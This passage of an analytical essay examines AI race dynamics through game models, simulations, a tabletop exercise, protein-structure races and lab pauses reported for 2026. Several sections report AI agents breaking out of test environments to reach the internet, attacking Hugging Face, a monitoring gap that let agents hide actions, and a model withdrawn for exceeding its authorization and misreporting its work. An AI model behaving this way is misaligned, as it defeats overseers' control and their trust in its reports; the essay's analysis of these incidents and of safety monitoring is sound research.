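| Gemini 3 Flash | 73% | maximum risk (35%) |
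| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 83% | maximum risk (40%) |

GPT-5.4-nano's average was similar to people's, but its opponent's last move carried just 7% of the predictive weight, so it reached that average in a different way. Comparing only the averages would miss this difference and make the model look like a good substitute for people.

The models also varied less than people did. A clustering program sorted the sequences of play into eleven common patterns and left some unclassified. The human players produced all eleven patterns, while 95% of GPT-5-nano's sequences fell into three and all of Claude Opus 5's fell into two. Someone who used one model to simulate several labs would probably underestimate how much real labs differ.

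Pham and colleagues varied their prompts to describe a company's executive at six levels of willingness to take risks. Moving from the lowest level to the highest raised Unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. People's own attitudes to risk had almost no relationship with how they played. A simulated race between a "cautious" lab and a "reckless" one may therefore mostly reflect what the researcher wrote in the prompt.

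A language model can also give a valid answer without following the game. To check for this, Pham and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, 685 questions about the race. It recalled the rules correctly 97.4% of the time, but correctly worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22.2% of the time and calculated expected payoffs correctly 16.7% of the time. A model like this can explain the rules correctly and still base its choices on a wrong score.

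These error rates probably don't apply to Claude Opus 5, which is far more capable. It almost always played Unsafe when the risk was low and almost never when it was high, which at least looks like a response to the stakes. But Pham and colleagues audited only the Qwen model, which isn't one of the seven in the comparison, so it's unclear how well those seven kept track of the race. The human players had at least passed a short comprehension test.

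Pham and colleagues also ran races with three, four and five players, which bears on the baseline's prediction that more teams mean more danger. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16%, 27% and 22% of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano 84%, 87% and 84%. Neither model's rate rose steadily with the number of players. This is weak evidence against the prediction, because adding players also changed the payoffs and lengthened the prompt, and there were only ten races for each combination of model, risk and group size.

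For now, language models seem useful for finding flaws in an experiment's design before people take part. To use a model as a stand-in for a lab, a researcher would first have to show that it tracks the state of the race, that its choices stay the same when the rules are reworded, and that it responds to rivals as real labs do. Showing that last point requires the data on labs that the simulation is supposed to replace.

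### Role-playing games with states and companies

In these races, people and language models could only choose between two buttons. Intelligence Rising, a tabletop exercise that researchers in Oxford and Cambridge began developing in the late 2010s, gives players far more freedom. Two teams usually represent states, such as the United States and China, and two represent technology companies. In each turn, a team chooses up to two policy actions of its own invention and divides its research effort among AI projects, and it can keep either decision secret. A facilitator then decides what happens.

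*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reports patterns from 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. The companies usually ended up racing, and they often emphasised safety to governments while giving it low priority internally. Deception was common. In one example of play, Microsoft signed a treaty not to advance AI capabilities until safety research was complete, but secretly kept advancing them. Negotiations near the end of a game usually failed to satisfy both states, and players often broke the hasty agreements they did reach.

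Some of these patterns conflict with the simpler race models. Several teams often reached the most advanced AI on the same final turn, so there was no single winner. Losing states also used military force to stop the winner from deploying its system, whereas a losing team in the baseline model can only accept the result. Companies almost always raced when all research was public, although *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* predicts that immediate publication would remove their reason to hurry. Companies in the game compete for researchers as well as discoveries, which may explain why they still raced when discoveries were shared.

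The rules and the facilitators strongly influence these results, however. Gruetzemacher and colleagues designed the game so that companies race ahead unless governments act early, so governments could be expected to lag behind, and they usually did. When several teams built advanced AI, the facilitator rolled dice for the safety of each system, and one failure was enough for a bad ending. This rule builds in the earlier models' assumption that disasters are independent, so the games provide no evidence for that assumption.

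The three facilitators also helped design the game, judged the players' actions and co-wrote the paper. They filled in a record form for only 17 of the 43 games, so many findings rely on their memories, and they had regularly exchanged lessons with each other. The paper describes most findings with phrases such as "often" and "in most games" instead of counts.

The players were not a typical group either. Most games came about through word of mouth among people interested in AI risk, and all five conference games took place at effective altruism events, where concern about AI risk is widespread. Only four games were for groups from AI companies. In at least 25 games, more than half the players worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so. Many players therefore knew the field well, but experts who have read about AI races may act out the race they expect.

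I would use these games to find moves that the equations leave out, such as stealing a rival's research, nationalising a company or attacking a data centre. The games can't show how likely those moves are. A better test would be to run the same scenario many times with and without one rule, such as a duty to publish, using facilitators who don't know what the researchers expect.

### Scientists who race to publish

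Structural biologists, who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, have careers at stake when they compete. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, studied whether competition to publish first makes their work worse. In their model, a scientist decides how long to work on a project, without knowing how far a possible rival has got. If the project has potential P and the scientist spends time m on it, the expected reward is

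e⁻ʳᵐ · P · Q(m) · [πθ₁ + (1 − π)θ₂].

Here e is the mathematical constant, not enmity, and r measures how much the scientist discounts the future. Q(m) is quality, which rises with time, and π is the probability of finishing first, which falls with time. The first team to publish gets a share θ₁ of the credit and the second gets θ₂. When the gap between these shares is larger, scientists spend less time on a project, just as teams give up safety when enmity is higher in the baseline model. Scientists also spend less time when a rival is more likely to enter. Important projects attract more rivals, so Hill and Stein predict that scientists will do their worst work on the most important problems.

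They tested this with the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that held nearly 150,000 structures by the end of the study period. They counted two teams as competing if both were working on identical or nearly identical proteins at the same time. They estimated a protein's importance by predicting its future citations from facts scientists would have known at the start, such as the type of protein and the number of earlier papers about it. They judged quality using technical measures of how precise a structure is and how well it fits the experimental data. The archive calculates or checks these measures itself, so scientists can't exaggerate them.

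Hill and Stein found that proteins at the 90th percentile of importance were 4 percentage points, or 60%, more likely to be the subject of a race than those at the 10th. Scientists finished their work on the more important proteins more than two months faster, and the quality of that work was about 0.7 standard deviations lower.

The drop in quality looks large given that actual races rose by only 4 percentage points. Scientists may rush because they fear rivals who never appear, or important proteins may be harder to study. Controlling for difficulty barely changed the results, though such controls can't capture every difference in difficulty.

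A comparison with scientists who care less about being first provides stronger evidence. Structural genomics groups receive public money to add a wide variety of structures to the archive, and only about 20% of their structures appear in a journal, compared with more than 80% of those from other scientists. If important proteins had lower-quality structures only because they were harder to work on, quality should fall with importance by about as much in these groups as among other scientists. Hill and Stein found that it fell less. This is the best evidence in any of these settings for the prediction that people take more care when losing matters less to them. The groups might differ in other ways, for instance by choosing the easier of the important proteins, so the comparison isn't as good as a randomised experiment.

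Hill and Stein also ran a survey experiment with scientists from several fields, randomly varying how competitive a project seemed. In their answers, more competition led to faster work and fewer quality checks. Survey answers are less convincing than behaviour, but because competition was varied at random, it couldn't have depended on the project's difficulty.

Of the four settings, this one probably has incentives closest to an AI lab's, since trained professionals decided when their own work was good enough. It supports the claim that people cut corners when they fear a rival. It provides less evidence on whether six competitors are worse than three, because it mainly compares more and less important proteins rather than races with different numbers of teams.

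Cutting corners has very different consequences in the two fields, though. In biology, later teams usually made up for most of the lost quality by solving the same structure again. Hill and Stein put the cost of this extra work at $1.5 billion to $8.8 billion since 1971, which is wasteful but not irreversible. A biologist who publishes a mediocre structure first still gets most of the credit, while a lab whose AI causes a catastrophe may lose everything. Labs therefore have a reason for caution that the biologists lacked, so we can't assume the effect is as large among AI labs. A protein race also has a clear finish line, which AI development may not have.

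### What it costs to come second

*Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2025), another study of structural biologists, examined how losing such a race affects publication and careers. Projects that came second were nearly 20% less likely to appear in a top journal, according to an article quoted by iSchools, an association of university information schools. This is a real penalty, but far from losing everything. Hill and Stein also surveyed 877 structural biologists, who put the chance of being scooped at 27% on average and overestimated both that chance and the damage it would do.

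Race models usually assume that players know how much they could lose. Players who overestimate it take more risk than the prize justifies. In the baseline race between two labs with µ = 1.5, where neither lab knows its own or its rival's capability, an enmity of 1 leads to a 25% risk, while both labs choose full safety if enmity is 0.75 or less. If the labs act on an enmity of 1 but coming second is only three quarters as bad as they believe, their mistake accounts for the entire 25%.

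To look for the same mistake in AI, a researcher could ask lab leaders how much revenue and how many staff they would lose if a rival released a comparable model three months earlier, then compare their answers with what happened to labs in that position. Correcting an exaggerated fear would be cheaper than sharing profits or merging companies. The correction would help less if leaders mainly fear that a rival's AI would be unsafe, because sales figures wouldn't address that fear.

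## What AI labs have done under competition

The most direct way to test the baseline model is to compare its three predictions with what labs have done. The first is that labs with close rivals cut safety, because when capabilities are public, a leader with a small lead can take few precautions without being overtaken. The second is that no lab gains by slowing down alone. The third is that when enmity between labs is high, they take more risk once they know how capable their rivals are.

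Between July and December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each slowed some of their work without waiting for the other, which seems to contradict the model. However, labs have good reasons to announce a pause in training and to keep quiet about dropping a week of safety tests, so their announcements tend to make them look more careful than they are.

| When (2026) | Lab | What it held back | What continued | How it ended |
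|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–August | OpenAI | Some training of its newest models, for two weeks, and its largest planned run for longer | Smaller training runs, product work | Training resumed in stages |
| 20 September–1 October | OpenAI | Training and internal use of its most capable models | Product releases | Training resumed after repairs |
| Late September | OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Release of the cheaper GPT-6.1 Sol | GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November |
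| From November | Anthropic | First stage of training its next model, for at least six weeks | Smaller-scale research | Restart planned for January |

### OpenAI's two training pauses

OpenAI announced the first pause on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). For two weeks it had stopped reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model earns rewards for doing tasks well, on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned run was still on hold. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that smaller training runs and product work continued. OpenAI attributed the pause to its agents' attack on Hugging Face and to early evidence that its coming model Astra had reached the level of hacking ability the company classes as Critical.

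OpenAI said that securing its research systems had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". One part of this burden is monitoring models during training and testing, which OpenAI said uses computing power equal to roughly 20% of the inference (the running of trained models) being monitored. If all of a lab's research carried that overhead, a sixth of its research computing power would go to monitoring. The formula in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* implies that a racing lab would then finish the takeoff in about 19 months instead of 18. The true delay is probably shorter, because the overhead applies only to the work that OpenAI monitors.

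Some of what OpenAI disclosed fits the prediction that close rivals cut safety. Before July, it had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and did not monitor some training with tools. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that METR and Redwood Research later found further weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions. A company might well leave such gaps because it was hurrying to stay ahead, or because it had not imagined what its agents would do. Neither OpenAI's disclosure nor the Straits Times article ties the gaps to competition.

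OpenAI also began rewriting its Preparedness Framework, its main document on safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The changes it described in August were stricter, since it now wants stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training, not only before release. One would expect the opposite from a lab in a tightening race. But such documents are weak evidence of conduct. Bengio and colleagues report that twelve companies published or updated one in 2025 and that most risk management remains voluntary, which means companies can also loosen their rules.

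The second pause began on 20 September, after a research model used a configuration error to reach the internet. OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their test environments, fixed the flaws they found, cut off internet access and restarted training on 1 October. The pause lasted 11 days, according to the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

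Taken literally, the baseline predicts that labs abandon safety altogether when they know they are evenly matched. That is plainly false of OpenAI, which had rivals within a few points of it in the autumn and still stopped training twice. The weaker prediction, that safety falls as rivals get closer, is much harder to judge. The race became closer in 2026 and precautions increased, but the models also became more dangerous in the same months, and the baseline does not account for danger that grows with capability.

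### A cancelled release and the ones that went ahead

OpenAI also held back GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned update to its flagship. *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026) cites a New York Times report that the model didn't meet safety standards. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), OpenAI said the model wasn't good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what kind of work it had done.

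Those faults matter to safety, but customers also don't want an agent that exceeds its instructions and then misreports what it did. A lab therefore has commercial reasons to provide this kind of safety, which is a form of reliability. It gives up less by holding back a model that would have annoyed its buyers than by holding back one that would have sold well and endangered other people. GPT-6.1 Astra may have fit both descriptions in part.

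OpenAI also had other products to sell during the second training pause. It lists GPT-6 Sol and Luna as released on 22 September and GPT-6.1 Sol on 29 September, and it advertised GPT-6.1 Sol as having nearly Astra's intelligence at a fifth of the price. Training is for products that launch months later, so a lab can stop it for 11 days without missing a launch.

GPT-6.2 Astra followed on 17 November. According to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026), OpenAI rated it Critical for cybersecurity, and it was the company's first public model rated High for self-improvement, the ability to speed up the development of new AI. OpenAI expanded its monitoring and tightened its filters for dangerous requests at the same time. This is consistent with risk compensation, in which a lab improves its safeguards and then uses them to release something more powerful.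 Outsiders can't yet tell how well the new safeguards work, so they can't tell whether the public ended up safer than it would have been with GPT-6.1.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier" on 12 September, arguing that AI progress should slow enough for safety to keep up. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest labs had endorsed a slower pace within nine hours.

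How much such endorsements matter depends on the game. In a prisoner's dilemma they have no effect, because each lab does best by agreeing in public and racing anyway. If racing and pacing are both equilibria, talk can help labs settle on pacing. Events in the weeks after the endorsements don't show which game the labs were playing. OpenAI paused eight days later, but it did so because an agent had reached the internet. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile blog post that is weak evidence for anything beyond the release dates.

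On 30 November, Amodei published a second part. Anthropic had put off its next model's pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which he says the main purpose was to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. He wrote that no incident had prompted the delay, and he called six weeks very substantial in a race where American labs are rarely more than a few months apart.

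Anthropic had also moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 other employees, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Smaller-scale research continued, and Amodei acknowledged that this research would recover some of the lost time. Freedom Bunker reports that Anthropic also stopped general releases of new frontier models until it gets better at spotting misuse.

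This case is the hardest to reconcile with the baseline, because Anthropic delayed its most important project without an emergency while its rivals were shipping. But it slowed down only relative to its own plans. Weeks earlier, METR had examined the company's internal data and estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before, partly because AI was helping. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reported both the delay and the estimate. A lab that works at double speed for 46 weeks and then stops for six still makes about 77% more progress in the year than it would have at the old speed.

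### What it costs to slow down a little

The prediction that no lab will slow down alone is weaker than it sounds. At an equilibrium, each lab is already doing as well as it can, so slowing down or speeding up slightly hardly changes its payoff.

In the baseline race between two labs, with µ = 1.5, full enmity and no knowledge of either lab's capability, both labs choose a safety level of 0.75. If one lab alone raises its level to 0.85, its chance of winning falls from 50% to about 44%. But its AI is more likely to work if it wins, so its expected payoff falls only from 0.375 to 0.370, or a little over 1%. The risk of disaster falls from 25% to about 21%. Going from 0.75 to full safety would reduce the lab's expected payoff by about 7%.

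In the calibration of *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, a lab that arrives six weeks after two level rivals has a 31% chance of winning the prize, compared with 33% if all three arrive together. A lab whose leaders care even slightly about anyone outside the company would accept that delay. A lab might therefore wait six weeks even in a race where every lab would refuse to wait a year. A lab giving up most of its lead would be much stronger evidence against the models.

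The same reasoning applies to another of Anthropic's steps. The company now waits 14 days before using any new model that advances the frontier to help develop later ones, with an exception for safety work. Amodei wants Congress to require every frontier lab to wait 60 to 90 days. If each new model makes research 20% faster than the one before, a lab that waits 14 days loses a little over two days of progress, and one that waits 60 to 90 days loses 10 to 15.

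Anthropic adopted a less demanding form of restraint on its own and called for laws that would impose a more demanding form on every lab. A lab that took the danger seriously and believed the race models would behave this way, but so would a lab that wanted credit for restraint while giving up little.

### Whether rivals gained

OpenAI's position slipped after its pauses, and by November GPT-6 Astra had fallen behind Claude Fable 5.2 on Epoch AI's index. But leads on the index usually last only weeks, so OpenAI would probably have lost its lead even without the pauses. The two training pauses lasted 25 days in total. Even if all progress had stopped during them, OpenAI would have lost about one point at the index's usual pace.

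By mid-November OpenAI was claiming to have overtaken Anthropic again. According to InfoCity, OpenAI said that GPT-6.2 Astra beat Fable 5.2 by 5.5% on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multistep professional work, at a twentieth of the cost. These results show no sign of lasting damage from the pauses, though OpenAI chose the benchmarks.

It is too early to judge Anthropic's delay of pretraining from November to January. Even without the delay, customers would not have seen the affected models for months. Rivals didn't learn of the delay until the end of November, so their November releases can't have been attempts to exploit it.

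Competition with China limits how far Amodei would slow down. He wrote that pausing AI development altogether would be undesirable, partly because, in his view, authoritarian states must not build AI first. He estimated that the American lead over Chinese models was rarely more than six to 12 months. In the baseline model's terms, his enmity towards China is high, and a long pause would use up the whole lead.

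ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* questions whether a US slowdown would let Chinese labs catch up. It puts them six to seven months behind, and estimates that they would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow closely. Chinese labs distill American models, copy efficiency gains that others have already proved, and pick up leaked ideas, so they have less to learn from when the leader holds its models back. If copying saves them six months and American labs delay their releases by six months, the gap between the two countries' best models may hardly change. Restricting the leader's computing power would shrink its lead more, though ChinaTalk doubts that the lead would disappear.

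The baseline model assumes that a team's capability doesn't depend on what other teams do. If followers do depend on the leader, a pause by the leader slows them too, so the leader loses less by slowing alone than c − s implies. The argument is weaker for a race between American labs, where the companies closest behind the leader do more of their own frontier research.

### What labs know about each other

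The prediction that knowledge of rivals raises risk has the least evidence bearing on it. Labs learned a good deal about each other in the autumn of 2026. METR published its estimate of Anthropic's speed, and every launch included benchmark comparisons with named competitors. At the end of November, OpenAI promised to publish regular results for perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. The company considers it the closest thing to a model's IQ. Its chief scientist admitted that labs calculate perplexity in different ways, so rivals may learn less from the results than the promise suggests.

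The cluster of launches in November is the closest thing to a test. GPT-6.2 Astra came out eight days after Fable 5.2, and Google's Gemini 4 Neon came out a day after that. Training a frontier model takes longer than eight days, so OpenAI could not have built its model in response to Fable 5.2. It could have moved the launch forward, and might have done so by shortening either the final safety tests or marketing. The date also may not have moved at all. The order of the launches doesn't show which of these happened, but a record of the planned and actual end dates of testing would.

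Emery-Xu and colleagues found that the effect of public knowledge depends on how decisive the race is, so even a clear answer would not transfer to other races. If labs grew more careful after learning about their rivals, the baseline could be wrong about information, or AI development could just be less decisive than the baseline assumes.

### An accord without a speed limit

Five AI developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI) and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which dates from 29 September. It calls for each company to have internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, an internal team to check that those controls work, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to oversee the results. The accord is voluntary, sets no penalties and doesn't require companies to publish what the auditors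 find. It also doesn't limit the speed of AI development, as *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* stresses.

The paper's model implies that such an agreement won't slow the race, because each lab still gains as much from getting ahead. The audits could make AI safer in other ways, but labs would offset part of that gain by racing faster. In the paper's calibration, if safety research became 25% more productive and labs didn't speed up, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63%. But labs respond by raising the share of computing power they devote to capability research from 50% to 61%, and the probability falls only to 66%. Across the cases the paper calculates, the faster race cancels 26% to 34% of the safety benefit.

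These results assume that labs' expectations about one another stay the same. But the signatories agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, and outside auditors give each company some assurance that the others are taking precautions. If these measures made labs less sure that a rival would go ahead regardless, they could reduce the pressure to race even without a rule about speed. Audits would help less if their findings stayed private.

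The accord fits the baseline in one respect. Six competitors agreed on precautions that don't affect their relative positions, but not on pace, which is what they compete over. Competition law could also explain why they didn't agree on pace. Rivals who agree to slow down together risk prosecution as a cartel, and OpenAI asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be legal, according to UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*, the Chinese version of its article. In the models, labs should find it easier to slow down together than alone. The law may make it harder, which would help explain why the slowdowns of 2026 came from one company at a time.

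### Why the labs slowed down

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* suggests the explanation most favourable to the labs: profit-maximising firms pace themselves when the shared danger is high enough. This fits Anthropic's delay, which did not follow an incident. It also fits that each lab was at or near the top of the rankings when it slowed down, because in the paper's model the leader waits. It fits Google's run of releases less well, because a shared danger threatens Google too. But Google may judge the danger to be smaller, and releasing models isn't the same as training bigger ones.

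A simpler explanation for OpenAI's pauses is that its agents had broken out and it could not safely keep running them until it had repaired the security holes. The second pause began with a breach and ended once OpenAI had made repairs, and in August the company restored its workloads one by one as they met the new security standard. A chemical plant would also shut down to fix a leaking valve, whatever its competitors were doing, so these pauses are weak evidence about how labs behave in a race.

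Security can also explain part of Anthropic's delay. Better protection for the weights protects Anthropic's lead by making the model harder for a rival or a foreign state to steal. In the baseline's terms, some of those six weeks went into defending c rather than raising s. The company also says it has fixed more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities.

Fear of lawsuits and regulators would lead to similar behaviour. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, and each of them could in principle complain or sue. The lab itself would bear those consequences, so they affect its decision even where a shared disaster might not. If this explanation is right, labs should be most careful about dangers with identifiable victims, such as break-ins, and less careful about a catastrophe that would leave nobody able to bring a claim. OpenAI's emphasis on containing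 its agents is consistent with this explanation, but containment would also be the sensible place to start if the company feared something worse.

Critics suspect another motive for supporting regulation. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic in 2025 of using fear to obtain rules that would protect it from competitors. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, made a related complaint about the November essay, arguing that if rules apply only to labs that can afford large legal teams, those labs will end up writing them. The economist Alex Tabarrok replies that companies usually capture regulators slowly and in private, whereas the argument over AI is public and most people are wary of the industry. The accusation explains the essays better than it explains the delay, because a company can lobby for rules without postponing its own product, although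 postponing it makes the lobbying more believable.

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, after an offering that raised $81 billion. Amodei announced the delay 11 days later, and the shares rose 15.9% that day. Reed Albergotti, an editor at Semafor, argues that slowing down helps the labs' finances because each new model costs far more than the last, and investors can see a clearer path to profit if spending eases. If he is right, going slower would raise a lab's payoff even apart from any safety benefit, which contradicts the central assumption of the race models.

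One day's share price is poor evidence for this because, according to UA.News, a brokerage issued its first recommendation of the stock and Anthropic joined a major index on the same day. The timing doesn't fit the theory perfectly either. If Anthropic had expected investors to welcome a delay, it would have done better to announce it before selling them $81 billion of shares. It may have waited because it expected them to react badly. OpenAI has put off its own listing until next year, and its pauses came too soon after the break-ins for the listing to be a likely cause.

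### What would separate the explanations

All of these pressures grew during the same five months and pushed in the same direction. The labs themselves gave the reasons for their pauses, and no one can observe what OpenAI would have done in August without the attack on Hugging Face.

More cases of the same kind would do little to show whether labs pause because they fear a shared disaster or only because they want to repair their own security. Suppose a pause is 60% likely under the first explanation and 50% likely under the second. Four independent pauses would then turn even odds between the two into odds of about two to one in favor of the first. The four cases of 2026 are weaker evidence than that, because three of them come from one company in the same period of trouble.

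Cases where the explanations predict different behavior would be more informative. If a lab gave up several months without a recent breach, a planned share sale or pending legislation, that would point to shared danger as the reason. If labs pause only after their agents escape, and only until the repairs are finished, security is the better explanation. Anthropic's restart will be one test. Amodei has said that the delay will continue if the company isn't satisfied with its progress by January. If Anthropic wrote down beforehand what would satisfy it and let an outside evaluator check, a restart would show whether the company had met its standard or had resumed only because January had arrived. Without a written standard, a restart in January is compatible with every explanation.

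To find out whether labs cut safety when rivals are close, researchers need to know how long labs planned to test each model, how long they actually tested it, and when competitors released theirs. A rival's launch often comes as a surprise, so it is close to a random shock for any model in testing at the time. If labs systematically finish testing those models earlier than planned, competition is the likely reason. Testing times alone are of little use, because a shorter test may only reflect a smaller model or better tools.

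Suppose testing takes 30 days on average, with a standard deviation of 10 days, and a rival's launch shortens it by five days. To have an 80% chance of detecting the effect, a researcher would need about 63 models in testing during such a launch and another 63 for comparison. OpenAI released six language models in the eight weeks from 22 September, and three labs working at that rate would supply enough models in a little over a year.

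The labs already have records of their testing dates and of how they split computing power between capability and safety research. METR has seen internal data at Anthropic, and METR and Redwood have reviewed OpenAI's systems, so labs can give outsiders access. Amodei wants the law to give evaluators the same kind of access as employees. Evaluators with that access could record the testing dates and the computing split, then publish them once they are too old to help competitors.

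## Whether calling it a race makes it one

In several models where players decide repeatedly, the outcome depends on what each player expects the others to do. Talk can change those expectations, so calling AI development a race might help make it one.

In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948), the sociologist Robert K. Merton described this kind of effect, in which a false belief about a situation leads people to act in ways that make the belief true. In his example, a rumour spreads that a sound bank is insolvent, depositors rush to withdraw their money, and the bank fails because no bank keeps enough cash to repay everyone at once. If the bank had already been insolvent, the rumour would not have been a self-fulfilling prophecy, because it would only have made the bank fail sooner.

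*An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018) considered the risks of race rhetoric separately from the risks of an actual race. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance at Cambridge, has since called the story of a US-China race for lasting dominance a "dangerous fiction" that could fulfil itself, according to *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a Transformer article by one of his co-authors. The claim that the story could fulfil itself has four steps.

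- American leaders hear that China is racing to build AGI first.
- They fund faster development and remove rules that slow it down.
- Chinese leaders notice, and conclude that the United States wants an advantage that would threaten them.
- They speed up too, and the race that the Americans wrongly believed in now exists.

Arbel and Tokson explain the last two steps with the security dilemma, a concept from international relations. A state arms to protect itself, its rival sees a threat and arms in response, and both end up less secure. Each round of investment then looks like proof that the other side was racing all along.

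### How false the belief is

The race among companies is real. Ó hÉigeartaigh's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* distinguishes it from a race between states. A self-fulfilling prophecy, in Merton's sense, begins as a false belief and then makes itself true, so calling AI development a race could be one only for states.

Fear of a bad winner did help create the race among companies. Musk testified that he co-founded OpenAI as a counterweight to Google, and researchers alarmed by OpenAI's pace left to found Anthropic. In both cases, people who worried about where AI was heading added a competitor. In the baseline model with µ = 1.5, full enmity and no capability known, going from one team to three raises the risk from 0 to 50%.

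The evidence that China is racing to build AGI is mixed. Transformer reports that the AI+ Initiative, China's main plan for the technology, never mentions AGI or superintelligence and concentrates on spreading AI through the economy. The five-year plan released in March 2026 says only that China will "explore development paths" for general AI. The government has also made no concerted effort to centralise computing power, which a state-led AGI project would need. But the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI, and *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* puts the investment behind Alibaba's roadmap at more than $53 billion.

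Published plans are also weak evidence of secret aims, and it is hard to tell whether a country has chosen not to race or is unable to. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that betting everything on scale would make little sense for Chinese labs, which have fewer advanced chips and less capital. If that is why China holds back, a larger supply of chips could change its behaviour whatever anyone in Washington says.

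American officials seem to have believed in the race. Axios reporters wrote in January 2025 that every background conversation with President Biden's senior officials came back to China. In 2017, according to a New Yorker report cited by Transformer, Altman warned US intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions of dollars of public money to compete. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch.

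It is less clear whether the government acted on the belief. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* points out that Washington has repeatedly loosened its chip export controls, for example by allowing sales of Nvidia's H200 to China under certain conditions. A government determined to win a race would be unlikely to let its rival buy those chips.

China's reaction is the least documented step. Palladium's *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable* warns that China might act pre-emptively if it takes Western talk of AI dominance seriously, but this is a forecast. The best direct evidence is an anecdote from the summer of 2025, when the White House published a plan that opened by announcing a race for global dominance in AI. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai at the time, where a Chinese participant said the plan made things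 very hard for people in China who argue for safety guardrails. This shows how American rhetoric could weaken the cautious side of a Chinese debate, but not that China sped up.

Governments' actions may matter more than their words. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes US technology controls and China's responses as a snowball effect, in which each measure provokes the next. If Chinese leaders are reacting to the controls, American politicians would change very little by no longer saying "race."

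### When words can decide the outcome

In a prisoner's dilemma, racing is the better choice whatever the rival does, so a leader who comes to trust the rival more still has no reason to stop racing. In a stag hunt, each player prefers restraint if the other shows restraint. The name comes from a story by the philosopher Jean-Jacques Rousseau, in which hunters can catch a stag only if all of them keep to their posts, but any one of them can catch a hare alone. A hunter does best by staying if he expects the others to stay, and by going after a hare if he expects them to leave.

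The model of a superintelligence moratorium in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* contains both games. Two states each choose to race or to pause. A winner that raced has a 15% risk of causing a catastrophe, and a winner that paused has none. Racing improves a state's odds of winning as much as an extra 0.15 of capability would. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. Both states lose C in a catastrophe, and C can be larger than the prize.

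The table shows one state's payoffs when both states are equally capable, W is 1, and luck has a modest effect, so a racing state beats a pausing one 82% of the time.

| Cost of catastrophe, C | Both pause | Race while rival pauses | Pause while rival races | Both race | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.06 | 0.28 | Racing |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.45 | −0.06 | 0.13 | Both |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.08 | −0.43 | −0.33 | Both |
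| 10 | 0.50 | −0.53 | −1.04 | −1.08 | Pausing |

The game is a prisoner's dilemma at a cost of 1 and a stag hunt at costs between about 1.6 and 8.9. At higher costs, a state does better to pause even if its rival races. A state's beliefs about its rival can determine the outcome only in the middle range, which resembles the region with two equilibria in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

Even in that range, talk ends a pause only if it changes beliefs enough. At a cost of 2, a state should pause only if it thinks the chance that its rival will race is below about 21%. At a cost of 5, the limit is about 80%. If alarming speeches raised a government's estimate from 10% to 50%, it would abandon its pause at a cost of 2 but keep it at a cost of 5. As in Tan's model of deployment, a government that fears the technology more is harder to frighten into racing.

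The two states also have to be close in capability. If one leads by 0.1, the range with two equilibria shrinks to costs between about 2.8 and 4.3. If the lead is more than about 0.13, there is a single equilibrium at every cost. At a lead of 0.2 and a cost of 2, for instance, the leader pauses and the laggard races, and neither would act differently if it changed its mind about what the other will do. So the claim that rhetoric creates the race is most plausible when the states are nearly equal. People who say both that China is far behind and that American rhetoric could start a race need some other reason for China to respond.

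### Talk that changes the stakes

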